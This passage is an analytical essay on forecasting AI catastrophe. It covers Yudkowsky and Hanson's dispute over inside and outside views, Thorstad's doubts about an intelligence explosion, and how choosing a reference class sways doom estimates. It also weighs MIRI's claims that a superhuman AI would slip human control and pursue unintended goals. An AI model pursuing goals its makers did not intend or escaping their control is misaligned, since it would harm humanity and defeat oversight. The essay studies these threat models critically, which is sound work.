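By 2013 Yudkowsky had found a respected precedent in economics for his objection to the outside view. The Phillips curve describes a trade-off between unemployment and inflation, in which one tends to be low when the other is high. Economists had observed it while the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Federal Reserve stopped doing so in order to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation and acted accordingly, and the curve shifted. In the 1970s the United States had both high inflation and high unemployment.

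In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that a regularity observed under one policy can't be relied on to predict the effects of a different policy, because people change the behaviour that produced the regularity. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. It implies that economists should instead model things the policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and the available technology and resources. Economists call these parts of a model its microfoundations.

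Yudkowsky argued that past growth rates depended on the human brain staying the same, much as the Phillips curve had depended on the Federal Reserve's old policy. Everyone who contributed to known technological progress had roughly the same kind of brain. They could invest their gains in more people, better tools and better education, but not in larger or faster brains. An AI could invest in more computing power, greater speed and better thinking methods, so he expected a curve fitted to human history to underestimate its progress.

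He used the same reasoning against Hanson's picture of an economy filled with copies of human minds. Humans have about four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, he argued, yet no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual work. He therefore expected adding more minds to help less than making them larger or faster, and much less than improving their design. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't put numbers on any of these gains, but he thought they all pointed "way up", which would make Hanson's estimates too low. In response to a draft, Hanson said that every model has to leave something out, and that leaving out a factor doesn't mean considering it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that these omissions all pushed the estimate in the same direction.

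The comparison with Lucas supports only part of this. A change in causes is a reason to trust an old curve less, but it doesn't determine which way the curve will move, or how far. Yudkowsky's claim about direction depends on his separate argument about faster and better minds. Unlike the Phillips curve, Hanson's series already spans several changes in what drove growth, from hunting to farming to industry, so he wasn't simply extending a trend from within one era. Yudkowsky could answer that people had much the same brains before and after the two best-documented jumps, farming and industry.

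Yudkowsky accepted that his approach had weaknesses of its own. Complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and a modeller who assumes curves that nobody can observe directly has many chances to go wrong. He also complained that Hanson's range for the next doubling time was narrower than anyone's knowledge justified, but acknowledged that this amounted to saying "I don't know, so you can't know either!" and warned readers to be suspicious of that argument.

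### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered the dialogue in *Parsing The Parable*. He denied having said that outside views beat inside views, and said he thought both were valuable, usually about equally so. He also rejected the idea that uncertainty favours the inside view. Someone who models the causes of a poorly understood event must still choose a few factors to include and decide how likely their possible values are, and people will disagree about those choices just as they disagree about reference classes.

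This is a strong reply to Phaecrinon because, even if causal claims about AI are testable in principle, two people with different models may be as unable to settle their disagreement before the AI exists as two people with different reference classes. Hanson asked for clear results that others could review, especially on whether one AI project would gain far more than the rest. He wrote that so far he had heard only that nobody knew enough to rule this out, which he considered a weak argument.

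People who prefer the inside view usually claim that their case is exceptional. Hanson reminded readers of the dotcom boom, when the old rules supposedly didn't apply to the new economy. In the 2005 emails he had even suggested treating forecasts of supposedly unique events as a reference class of their own. The reminder is useful, but it can't show whether a particular case is exceptional. If people claim an exception whether or not they have one, the claim isn't evidence either way. A forecaster has to examine the reasons given for it, and that requires some inside-view reasoning.

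Hanson's most demanding reply concerned abstractions, the general concepts a forecaster uses to group and explain events. In *Test Near, Apply Far*, a December 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes in his report, Hanson argued that people can invent new concepts far too easily, so they should test them on familiar matters and apply only the successful ones to remote matters like future AI. "Far is just the wrong place to try new things," he wrote. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's concepts did not meet this standard because Yudkowsky had mostly worked them out for himself and few other analysts had applied them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the statistician I. J. Good had first proposed that a smart machine could make itself ever smarter. Hanson replied that earlier accounts had been vague compared with the usual work on economic growth.

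A concept that meets this standard may still fail for remote events, if they differ from familiar ones in the respect that matters. Economists had tested the Phillips curve on real data before it shifted. But Yudkowsky's concepts could also have been tested on familiar events. For example, it should be possible to measure whether a research team gains more from faster tools or from more members. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky partly met Hanson's demand by proposing that each side write down its assumed returns on investment in intelligence, so that evidence from chess programs, chip-making and human evolution could rule out some of those assumptions.

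Hanson also doubted that there was a sharp boundary beyond which past cases stop being useful. In a 2010 reply to Yudkowsky's post about the outside view as a conversation-halter, he agreed that the two views form a continuum, with outside views relying more on surface features that many people have found useful and inside views more on internal features and longer chains of inference. He thought the important thing was how well grounded the concepts were.

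Yudkowsky's own dialogue fits the idea that predictions become gradually less reliable as cases differ more from those already observed. Phaecrinon says that someone who has watched many people sleep can predict another person's sleep with confidence and a cat's with less, and that death is much further from what they have observed. Plato answers that a poor estimate may still be the best one available. If reliability does fade gradually, showing that AI is unprecedented is a reason to give Hanson's growth series less weight, but not to ignore it.

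### Is the support for an intelligence explosion lopsided?

Yudkowsky's rule permits a conclusion about AI only if the support for it is lopsided. One way to test that support is to consider *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), in which the philosopher David Thorstad examined the claim that self-improving AI will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad granted that machines might reach roughly human intelligence, but he had doubts about what would happen next.

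One of his five reasons is about the burden of proof. The claim is extraordinary, so he gives it very low probability until someone produces equally strong evidence. The others are about why growth slows down:

- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
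- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If nine tenths of the work in a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the process can become at most ten times as fast.
- Physical limits get in the way. By 2022 the smallest transistors were only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in performance.

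Thorstad's most relevant figures are about Moore's Law. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending vastly more money and labour. Thorstad uses this against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* models the growth of a system's intelligence as the design effort applied to it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom got explosive growth by assuming that resistance falls as intelligence rises. He supported this by supposing that computing had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which Thorstad's figures contradict.

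Yudkowsky's 36-month calculation makes the same assumption, so the same correction applies. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold over 43 years. At one doubling every two years, this means each doubling needed about 14 per cent more research than the one before. With that increase included, each step in Yudkowsky's series takes 57 per cent as long as the previous step instead of half as long, and the total rises from 36 months to about 42. The acceleration would stop only if the research needed doubled with every doubling in speed, and the historical increase was much smaller than that. The growing scarcity of ideas is therefore a weaker objection than it looks, at least if research speeds up as much as the chips do.

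Bottlenecks are a more serious problem, because they break that link. If a tenth of the 18 months were spent building factories and running physical tests, which faster thinking cannot shorten, no doubling could take less than 1.8 months. Chips would still improve about a thousandfold in 18 months, so Yudkowsky's prediction that "things should speed up here" would be right, but progress would settle at a steady rate instead of continuing to accelerate. A self-improving AI could avoid this delay by rewriting its software, which needs no new factory, although it might meet other bottlenecks.

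Thorstad's evidence about performance bears on whether more computing power would make AI systems much better researchers. If each doubling of computing power improved research ability by the same amount, the percentage gain would shrink each time. It would eventually fall below the 14 per cent needed to keep up with the increasing difficulty, and progress would slow.

The evidence from games is hard to interpret, though, because whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Elo ratings measure playing strength in chess and Go, and a fixed difference in rating always means the same odds of winning. A player 400 points ahead has odds of about ten to one, and one 800 points ahead has odds of about a hundred to one. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Better software can also raise ratings without extra hardware.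 Yudkowsky notes that the chess program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating about 500 points above Deep Blue's while running on about a fifth of the computing power. Both sides need to know how much better an AI becomes at designing AI, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

The direct arguments for an intelligence explosion are no stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers produce proportionally more intelligent systems, citing the difference between what Turing could design and what an average person could. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement.

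The considerations lopsidedly favor Yudkowsky's modest claim that much faster researchers would speed up technological progress. Even with Thorstad's bottlenecks, progress could still speed up greatly. But some considerations favor an explosion and others count against it, and the result depends on quantities that neither man had measured. By Yudkowsky's own rule, the weak inside view doesn't justify a confident forecast of foom. It supports the later near-certain doom estimates even less, since these also depend on what a powerful AI would do.

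Thorstad's critique doesn't justify near-certainty in the other direction either. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. He is arguing against growth by several orders of magnitude, and an AI might need much less than that to be dangerous. He says that rejecting the singularity hypothesis helps to calm fears of an existential catastrophe only insofar as they depend on that hypothesis, so his argument doesn't address routes to doom that don't involve foom.

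## Can a reference class for AI catastrophe be chosen without assuming the answer?

Anyone who wants a base rate for AI catastrophe has to decide which past cases to count, and most people who argue about AI already know which choice would favour their side. Hanson and Yudkowsky faced this problem in their October 2005 emails. After Yudkowsky wrote that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI, Hanson proposed using such claims as the reference class. He would collect cases where someone predicted an event and said nothing else was similar to it, then count how many of the events happened and how long they took. A regression could then adjust for other characteristics of the predictions.

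Yudkowsky replied that a class invented after the question is asked is already biased. He argued that Kahneman's class of earlier curriculum teams had worked because it was obvious and nobody had to make it up, but Hanson had a good idea of what his data would look like when he defined his class. Yudkowsky asked why Hanson hadn't picked predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing list of relevant predictions, and whoever compiled one would have to judge which to include and would more easily remember the successes or the failures depending on what they hoped to prove. Yudkowsky wanted to reserve the term "outside view" for results a forecaster can look up in a statistical paper or get from an expert who knows what happened the last dozen times.

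Hanson answered the same day that one can do statistics on any set of items, and that bias comes from discarding items because of how they would change the result. He added that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear formulas often beat expert judgment. But a formula can only be compared with experts where there are many similar cases with known outcomes, such as patients with a diagnosis. Hanson's class doesn't even have agreed members, since the first powered flight might belong in it or might be ruled out because birds and gliders were similar enough.

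The project is still possible despite Yudkowsky's objection, because one person could write the rule for inclusion and someone else, who didn't know the rule's purpose, could collect the cases. More than four years after he objected, readers of LessWrong, a discussion site he had founded, were still asking for someone to assemble such a dataset.

### Reference class tennis

In November 2009, Yudkowsky called such arguments "reference class tennis". Commenting on taw's LessWrong post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), he said that many disputes end this way, with each side repeatedly going back to its own preferred set of similar cases. He preferred to look inside the thing in question. Another commenter replied that reference classes are far too often all we have.

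In early 2010, taw argued that belief in a technological singularity belongs in the same class as all other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and that such beliefs had always been wrong. One reader pointed out that a new world did arrive after the Industrial Revolution. Another argued that taw's scepticism belongs in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which had also always been wrong.

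Yudkowsky responded with his post on the outside view as a conversation-halter. He compared taw's class and Hanson's growth transitions with his own class of fundamental changes in how complex things come to be designed, whose two members were the origin of life and the change from evolution to human designers. From this class he would conclude that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will look far too conservative. He then pointed out that each class would seem right in retrospect if its favoured outcome occurred, which doesn't help anyone choose one beforehand. After a sudden takeoff by one AI, people would say it had resembled the origin of life. After a worldwide economic acceleration, they would compare it to the invention of agriculture. If nothing happened, they would compare the predictions to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

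Yudkowsky objected most to using a reference class to end a discussion. A forecaster who knows when a student finished the last three essays can reasonably stop there and predict the same again, because the next essay resembles the earlier ones. Yudkowsky saw no reason to stop so soon with AI. In 2021 he turned this into a rule that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than those members differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy.

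The rule is useful, but it oddly favours mixed classes. Animal brains and factories are so different that AI could join Hanson's series without standing out. Yet such a varied series is weaker evidence than a run of nearly identical essays.

The same problem arises in arguments over whether the outside view works for long-range forecasts. One LessWrong commenter cited the coal shortages feared in the 1890s, the food scares of the 1960s, and recessions that looked like the end of capitalism as cases where someone who ignored the details and looked at other decades would have forecast well. Yudkowsky suspected cherry-picking and offered nuclear weapons, powered flight, the Moon landing and the internet as counterexamples, but these may also be cherry-picked.

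Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the "one true analogy" for AI. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson denied this and again argued for using the established concepts of growth economics. Relying on them would at least stop people from inventing a reference class for the case at hand. But economists developed those concepts to explain how fast economies grow, so they are better suited to predicting rapid growth than to predicting whether anyone would survive it.

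### Four candidate classes

People have used at least four kinds of reference class for doom itself. Each gives the base rate of a different outcome, so the rates would not be comparable even if everyone agreed on the cases.

| Class | Outcome counted | Base rate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | The technology wiped out humanity | Zero | Earlier technologies did not make plans of their own |
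| Predictions of apocalypse | The prediction came true | Zero | Nobody survives to record a true prediction of extinction |
| Species that met a more capable one | The less capable species died out | Depends on which encounters count | No species designed its rival |
| First attempts at difficult engineering | The attempt failed | Varies by field | Most failures allowed another attempt |

People who think AI fears are exaggerated often use earlier new technologies as their reference class. The blogger algon33, in *the doomers were right*, sets out the usual version of their argument: critics warned that television would destroy reading, that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work, and yet the world thrived. According to the post, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee. But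 the outcomes of these cases were very different. Machines did put many textile workers out of work, as critics had warned. New technologies have often caused serious harm but have never caused human extinction, and neither fact helps much in judging a machine that could pursue its own goals.

Critics of Yudkowsky most often choose failed predictions of apocalypse as the reference class. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares him with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine from overpopulation. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asking how many years the world has to go on before people accept that the reason for expecting its end was wrong. That question is fair when a forecast has a date, but less fair when the forecast is about what will happen once somebody builds a superhuman AI, because the world's survival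 until then cannot refute it.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also groups expected technological apocalypses and looks for a common pattern in how the ideas spread. It grants that the reasoning behind each prediction needs separate evaluation, which is sensible because a true warning and a false one could spread in the same way.

Critics and forecasters of doom can each list past cases that support their view. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) notes that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares cite leaded petrol and Chornobyl in their book as catastrophic risks that people minimised or ignored. He answers with failed predictions of catastrophe, from Malthus on population to the Y2K computer bug. Each list contains only cases with the outcome its compiler wanted to illustrate. Calculating a base rate would require all warnings of similar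 seriousness, whether right or wrong. Some would still be hard to classify, such as the Y2K warnings, because programmers spent years repairing software before 2000 and the lack of major failures therefore doesn't prove the warnings were false.

Any list of extinction predictions also can't include one that came true, because nobody would be left to compile it. Suppose people had made fifty independent predictions, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming true. Humanity would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving them all, but any survivors would find fifty failures on record, just as they would if every prediction had been nonsense. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their own existence as evidence that the danger was small. If they may not, the failure of every past extinction prediction is no evidence about the risk of extinction.

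This problem affects only predictions of total extinction. If a predicted disaster had killed half of humanity, survivors would have recorded it, so the rarity of such disasters is evidence that warnings of vast catastrophe are usually wrong. We also have good reasons to reject most old prophecies without counting how many failed, since few people now think scripture or a comet can date the end of the world.

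The two remaining classes give more support to forecasts of doom. In the discussion of cousin_it's *in defense of the outside view* (2010), a commenter suggested treating AI as something like a new species and counting the species that competition had driven extinct. If the class is "species displaced by more capable ones", the base rate is 100 per cent by definition. A fair version counts every species that met a more capable one, including the rats and crows that live comfortably among people, and its base rate depends on what counts as a meeting. The class also leaves out that people choose how to build and train an AI, whereas displaced species did not design their competitors.

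The reference class of difficult engineering projects can support opposite conclusions about doom. cousin_it described human-level AI as a research project and noted that large projects often fail or run late, which is a reason to doubt that such AI will arrive on schedule. Yudkowsky and others who expect doom worry about a different failure, in which the AI works but the first attempt to make it safe doesn't. A history of failed projects therefore makes doom less likely if it suggests that people will fail to build the AI, and more likely if it suggests that they will build it and fail to control it. Most engineers have also been able to learn from a failed first attempt and try again, but whether AI developers could do so is one of the main points in dispute, and past engineering projects can't settle it.

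### Analogies in the case for doom

Yudkowsky says he prefers causal reasoning to analogy, but his case for doom uses analogies too. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* discusses one from his book with Soares. Early peahens developed a preference for large tails, which led males to grow ever larger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if evolution ran again in very similar circumstances, the result would be wildly different, and nobody, however clever, could predict the specifics. They use the comparison to argue that it is hard to foresee what goals a trained AI will have.

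Understanding AI says this is hard to reconcile with the book's claim that an AI could quickly learn to invent new life forms and self-replicating factories. If some systems are too complex for any intelligence to predict, the AI should have trouble predicting them too. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the AI would choose designs it could predict and would test the rest, as human engineers do. But the AI's success would then depend on how much testing it needs and how long the tests take, and the peacock example gives no evidence about either.

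An analogy like this can show that a mechanism is possible. If one process has produced results that nobody would have guessed from its selection rule, another might too. But a single example can't show how often unpredictable results would be fatal to humans, let alone that most would be. Likewise, leaded petrol and Chornobyl show that the people responsible sometimes ignore a serious danger, but not that they usually do, and neither came close to killing everyone.

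### How much the choice changes the answer

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the class. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that an outcome will occur in the next case, given that it occurred in *s* of *n* past cases:

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Under the rule, the forecaster starts by treating every underlying rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then gives more weight to the rates that fit the record better and takes the average. Unlike the raw proportion, the result is never exactly 0 or 1, so a short run of failures doesn't lead the forecaster to conclude that success is impossible.

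Suppose one forecaster lists 50 predictions of apocalypse, none of which came true, and another lists 4 species that met a more capable species, and 3 of the 4 died out. These numbers are made up for illustration.

| Record | Calculation | Estimate | 95 per cent range for the underlying rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 50 | 1/52 | about 2% | 0.05% to 7% |
| 3 in 4 | 4/6 | 67% | 28% to 95% |

The second estimate is about 35 times the first. Four cases leave a very wide range, but the two ranges don't overlap, so the small number of cases can't fully explain the difference. Both forecasters did the arithmetic correctly and disagree because they chose different classes.

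A forecaster can also change the estimate without changing the reference class. The first forecaster could find another 50 failed prophecies in an old book and cut the estimate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent without learning anything about AI. Someone who rejects every past case as irrelevant has no cases to count, and the rule then gives 50 per cent. That figure comes entirely from the assumption that all rates are equally likely, so it is no better supported than the other two.

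### Proposed remedies

In the 2010 post that provoked Yudkowsky's reply, taw proposed three ways to handle events that seem to belong to no reference class. People could accept that such events are very unlikely, as taw did. They could find a convincing class in which such events are common. Or they could identify a kind of situation where the outside view is consistently wrong and the data are too poor for precise prediction, but people can still predict reliably.

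The third option is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky, who could not produce such a record for his weak inside view. The first option also has a problem because small changes to taw's classes reversed the results. For example, taw argued against cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, on the grounds that things that promise eternal life have a success rate of zero. Another reader instead proposed the class of techniques for recovering from what people once considered irreversible death, which includes heart transplants and CPR.

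One commenter suggested a better rule, that a class should contain only predictions backed by a comparable inside view. This would exclude religious promises of eternal life and keep forecasts based on distant technology, but someone still has to judge which arguments are comparable. A low success rate for forecasts about distant technologies is mostly a reason to doubt that the technologies will arrive, so it becomes less relevant to doom as AI improves.

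*Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) recommends using several reference classes at once. Someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own usual preference for Asian food, giving more weight to whichever best predicts their enjoyment. They can then adjust for anything they know about the particular case, such as having just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. Muehlhauser also wanted people to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

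Combining reference classes works well when past results can set the weights. Diners know how often a friend has been right about restaurants, but nobody knows how often forecasts of AI's effects based on the history of species have been right. The forecaster therefore still has to make a disputed choice, this time about the weights. Weighting the two illustrative estimates equally gives 34 per cent, while giving the apocalypse class nine tenths of the weight gives 8 per cent.

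The method has a clear advantage, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of the estimates it combines. With these two classes, anyone who ends up at 99 per cent must have made a large adjustment from the inside view. Going from 34 to 99 per cent requires evidence about 190 times as likely to appear if doom is coming as if it isn't. Starting from the species class alone, at 67 per cent, would still require evidence about 50 times as likely. A sceptic who went from 34 to 0.1 per cent would need evidence more than 500 times as likely to appear if doom isn't coming as if it is.

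Muehlhauser's example of a successful inside view suggests that smaller adjustments are often wiser. Individual processors had kept getting faster for decades, but this trend broke down around 2004 because of energy use and heat, as someone who understood the physics could have expected. After a commenter asked whether anybody had really predicted this, a researcher working for Muehlhauser checked the semiconductor industry's standard forecasts. They had listed the main technical obstacles well in advance, with quite accurate dates, and included warnings that progress might stall, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would. The 2001 to 2005 editions even projected processor speeds that proved far too high, though the industry described these projections as targets. So people who understood the causes very well saw the danger in time and still didn't know whether the trend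 would break.

Muehlhauser also accepted that an outside view works best when the past cases have a similar causal structure to the new one. If so, a forecaster needs a theory of what would cause AI catastrophe before choosing a class. Someone who expects AI to behave like a tool will choose technologies, while someone who thinks it will compete with people will choose species. In *Are Meta Views Outside Views?*, Hanson considers making the best estimate with each view and combining the estimates, but he doubts that we know much about which topics suit which view.

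Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had once urged people to use the outside view far more, but later wanted to abandon the terms "inside view" and "outside view". In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he reported that people now used "outside view" to mean trend extrapolation, deference to experts, intuitive corrections for bias, and even the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 per cent of uses involved a reference class, and complained that the other methods benefited from the good reputation of that one. He wanted people to name the method they were using, and to say "analogy" when the cases were too few or too dissimilar to form a proper reference class. He also criticised forecasters who combine inside and outside views with weights chosen by intuition, and denied that forecasting tournaments supported this practice.

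Reviewers on LessWrong were divided over *Taboo "Outside View"*. One called its ban on the term too absolute and said the slogan had tended to make conversations worse. Another kept using "inside view" and "outside view" because they help distinguish reasoning about mechanisms and reasoning based on patterns. Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo thought this would still be an improvement, because the phrase would prompt others to ask which class the forecaster chose and why.

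Kokotajlo's proposal is useful mainly because it keeps people from treating a loose comparison as a statistic. In one of his sample sentences, the speaker is torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. Someone who says this is openly using an analogy and can't settle the question by counting cases. They have to explain what AI systems will be able to do, what goals they will have and how much control people will have over them, which requires an inside view.

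## How did forecasts of near-certain doom arise from this reasoning?

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought his weak inside view could support only loose, qualitative conclusions about AI. By 2022 he and Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), were telling readers that AI would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. These positions are more consistent than they look, because "everyone dies" is also a qualitative conclusion. It leaves open the date, the method and which company's AI does it. People can be very sure of a broad claim while knowing few of the details, but they need a reason to think the claim would hold for nearly every way the details could turn out.

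### What Yudkowsky and Soares forecast

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". According to the reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he claimed that humanity is very likely doomed because alignment, making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed a comment explaining that only the post's title and one of its answers were April Fool's jokes.

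The reply also reports his advice to maximise the log odds of survival. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent roughly doubles the odds, as does raising it from 50 to 67 per cent, so the two improvements count about equally on this scale. Someone who thinks survival is very unlikely can therefore still see a point in working for it.

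In June 2022 Yudkowsky followed this with *AGI Ruin*, a list of what he called "reasons why AGI will kill you". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. The phrase is unqualified but includes no percentage, so readers who interpret it as 95 or 99 per cent are supplying the number themselves.

Soares did give percentages in 2021, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his response to a report by Joseph Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Soares's figures imply a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he thought was probably too low. He attributed most of humanity's chance of survival to the possibility that AGI would take longer than he expected, and said he would give much better odds if it arrived after 2070.

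Soares's next figure, from July 2022, was higher and had a different deadline. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance of ruin at over 90 per cent "in our lifetimes". This covers only AI that pursues the wrong goals, not people deliberately using AI to cause a disaster. He added that several people had misread him as arguing that a small chance of ruin was worth worrying about because the harm would be so great.

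Yudkowsky had made a small bet much earlier, in the comments on a December 2008 post. A reader using the name Unknown predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly, and that the world would not end. Yudkowsky accepted $10 immediately and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if that happened. Ignoring interest, he would profit on average if the chance of having to pay was below 1 per cent.

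He also keeps the money if nobody builds such an AI, so the bet doesn't amount to a doom estimate of 99 per cent. If he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that someone would build one, the bet would be fair to him only if doom were at least 98 per cent likely once it was built. If he put the chance of anyone building it at 5 per cent, 80 per cent would be enough.

Yudkowsky dislikes being asked for his p(doom). A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”* quotes him as saying that expressing intuitions as log odds "may do violence to your own mind", and another recalls his 2008 advice that "Numbers should come from numbers". A third remembers him saying he would accept any solution that brought the chance of doom down to 50 per cent or less, but couldn't find the source. That figure shouldn't count as Yudkowsky's estimate, because it comes from someone else's memory and concerns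 the risk he would accept, which may be far below the risk he expects.

By January 2024, MIRI expected to prioritize policy and communications over research (MIRI, 2024). In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes the book as reaching "new heights of unambivalence". According to the review, MIRI believes its message and also thinks the public may respond better to a clear case than to a cautious one.

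The title is a conditional forecast, whereas Soares's figure of over 90 per cent was unconditional and already allowed for the chance that nobody builds the AI. Someone who thinks doom is 95 per cent likely if superhuman AI is built, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of anyone building it, thinks the overall chance of doom from superhuman AI is about 48 per cent. A commenter on Yudkowsky's objection to p(doom) warned that people confuse the two kinds of estimate. The commenter also said that an estimate for superintelligence built with present techniques may overstate the risk, because developers will be using different techniques by the time it can be built.

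Other people who worry about doom are much less certain. In August 2026 the blogger Liam Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reported that his estimate had risen from 3.38 to 17.42 per cent in just over a year, though the two decimal places don't make either figure more reliable. Shortly before publishing the earlier figure, he had debated Liron Shapira, a self-described AI doomer whose estimate, according to Robins, was roughly 50 per cent.

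### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their book by distinguishing easy predictions from hard ones. Lincoln Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples of easy predictions. One is that a person who plays the lottery won't win, even though nobody knows which numbers the person will pick or which will win. The other is that an ice cube that falls into hot water will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later.

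A post called *Book Review* quotes another passage from the introduction, in which Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very hard to predict when things will happen, who will do them and in what order. They think it is relatively easy to recognise that the laws of physics allow something and to predict that people will eventually do it. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the book's one easy prediction about AI is that people who build a superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

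The middle of the book tells a detailed story of how AI might kill everyone. In the online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the story is a prediction. They accept that any single path becomes very unlikely after a few specific choices, even if each choice looks plausible. They are confident in the outcome because they think many other paths lead to it.

This reasoning is valid, since the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the separate paths to it. Twenty mutually exclusive scenarios with a 1 per cent chance each add up to 20 per cent. But the remaining 80 per cent could also consist of many unlikely paths that end in survival. Describing more ways to die therefore can't establish near-certainty unless the descriptions cover almost everything that could happen. Soares says in his comments on Carlsmith that most of his hope comes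 from some surprise he hasn't thought of, so a count of the survival scenarios he can describe would leave out the ones he considers most likely.

The lottery and the ice cube don't have this problem. The rules of a lottery fix the number of combinations and make them equally likely, and physicists understand why almost every arrangement of the molecules ends with melted ice. People have also watched both processes many times. To make doom an equally easy call, Yudkowsky and Soares would need comparable knowledge of what share of the ways to build AI lead to bad outcomes.

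### Antipredictions

Yudkowsky had used the lottery for a similar purpose seventeen years earlier. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), the post under which he made his bet, he described a man on the street who was asked about his chances in a new Australian lottery. "Fifty-fifty," the man answered, "either I win or I don't." The man treated the two outcomes as equally likely, although only one combination of balls out of millions would win.

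Yudkowsky called "You won't win the lottery" an antiprediction, a claim that sounds bold but, according to its proponent, follows from assuming very little. Another of his examples, "They won't have a sense of humour", sounds like a specific claim about alien psychology, but he thought it only placed aliens outside the small part of the vast range of possible minds that contains humour.

In that post, he applied the idea to the speed of AI progress but not to doom. Soares made the corresponding claim about doom in a July 2022 post, writing that "most of the outcome space is full of AGI ruin" and that survival requires a narrow course. If nearly all the goals an AI could have would rule out a good future, then doom is the antiprediction. On this view, optimists make the same mistake as the man who gave himself even odds of winning.

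The weak point is how the argument measures the size of each part of the range. Yudkowsky's example about speed shows how much this matters. He supposed that a self-improving AI runs on processors performing two billion operations a second, and that if it fooms at all, it needs either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19. At that speed, 10^15 operations take about six days and 10^19 take about 160 years. He argued that the gap between these limits is small, so the AI will probably take less than a week or more than a century.

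The gap between a week and 160 years is small only on a logarithmic scale. The range from the shortest physically meaningful time to the age of the universe spans about 61 powers of ten, and the gap covers four of them, or 7 per cent. On a linear scale, 160 years is a negligible part of the age of the universe, and "less than a week" is the least likely answer of all. Yudkowsky admitted that this was "a pretty naive version" of the argument. The example concerns foom, but an argument about possible goals also depends on the choice of scale, and there is no agreed scale for goals.

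AI developers also don't pick goals at random. One reader of the 2008 post replied that useful traits would be common among minds that evolved separately, so humour in aliens wasn't such an unreasonable guess. Another answered that there are probably many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves. They were arguing about what evolution tends to produce, and counting conceivable minds could not settle that. Carlsmith makes the related point that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that creates AI.

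Soares made an argument about that process in an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that humans evolved to enjoy sugary and fatty food because this led our ancestors to eat well, and that people with better technology then invented Oreos and Doritos. A small difference between what evolution favoured and what people wanted became a large one. He expects the same with AI, because "You don't get what you train for." This gives a reason to expect bad goals, which the size of the range alone does not. But it is a claim about how training works, so it assumes much more than an antiprediction should.

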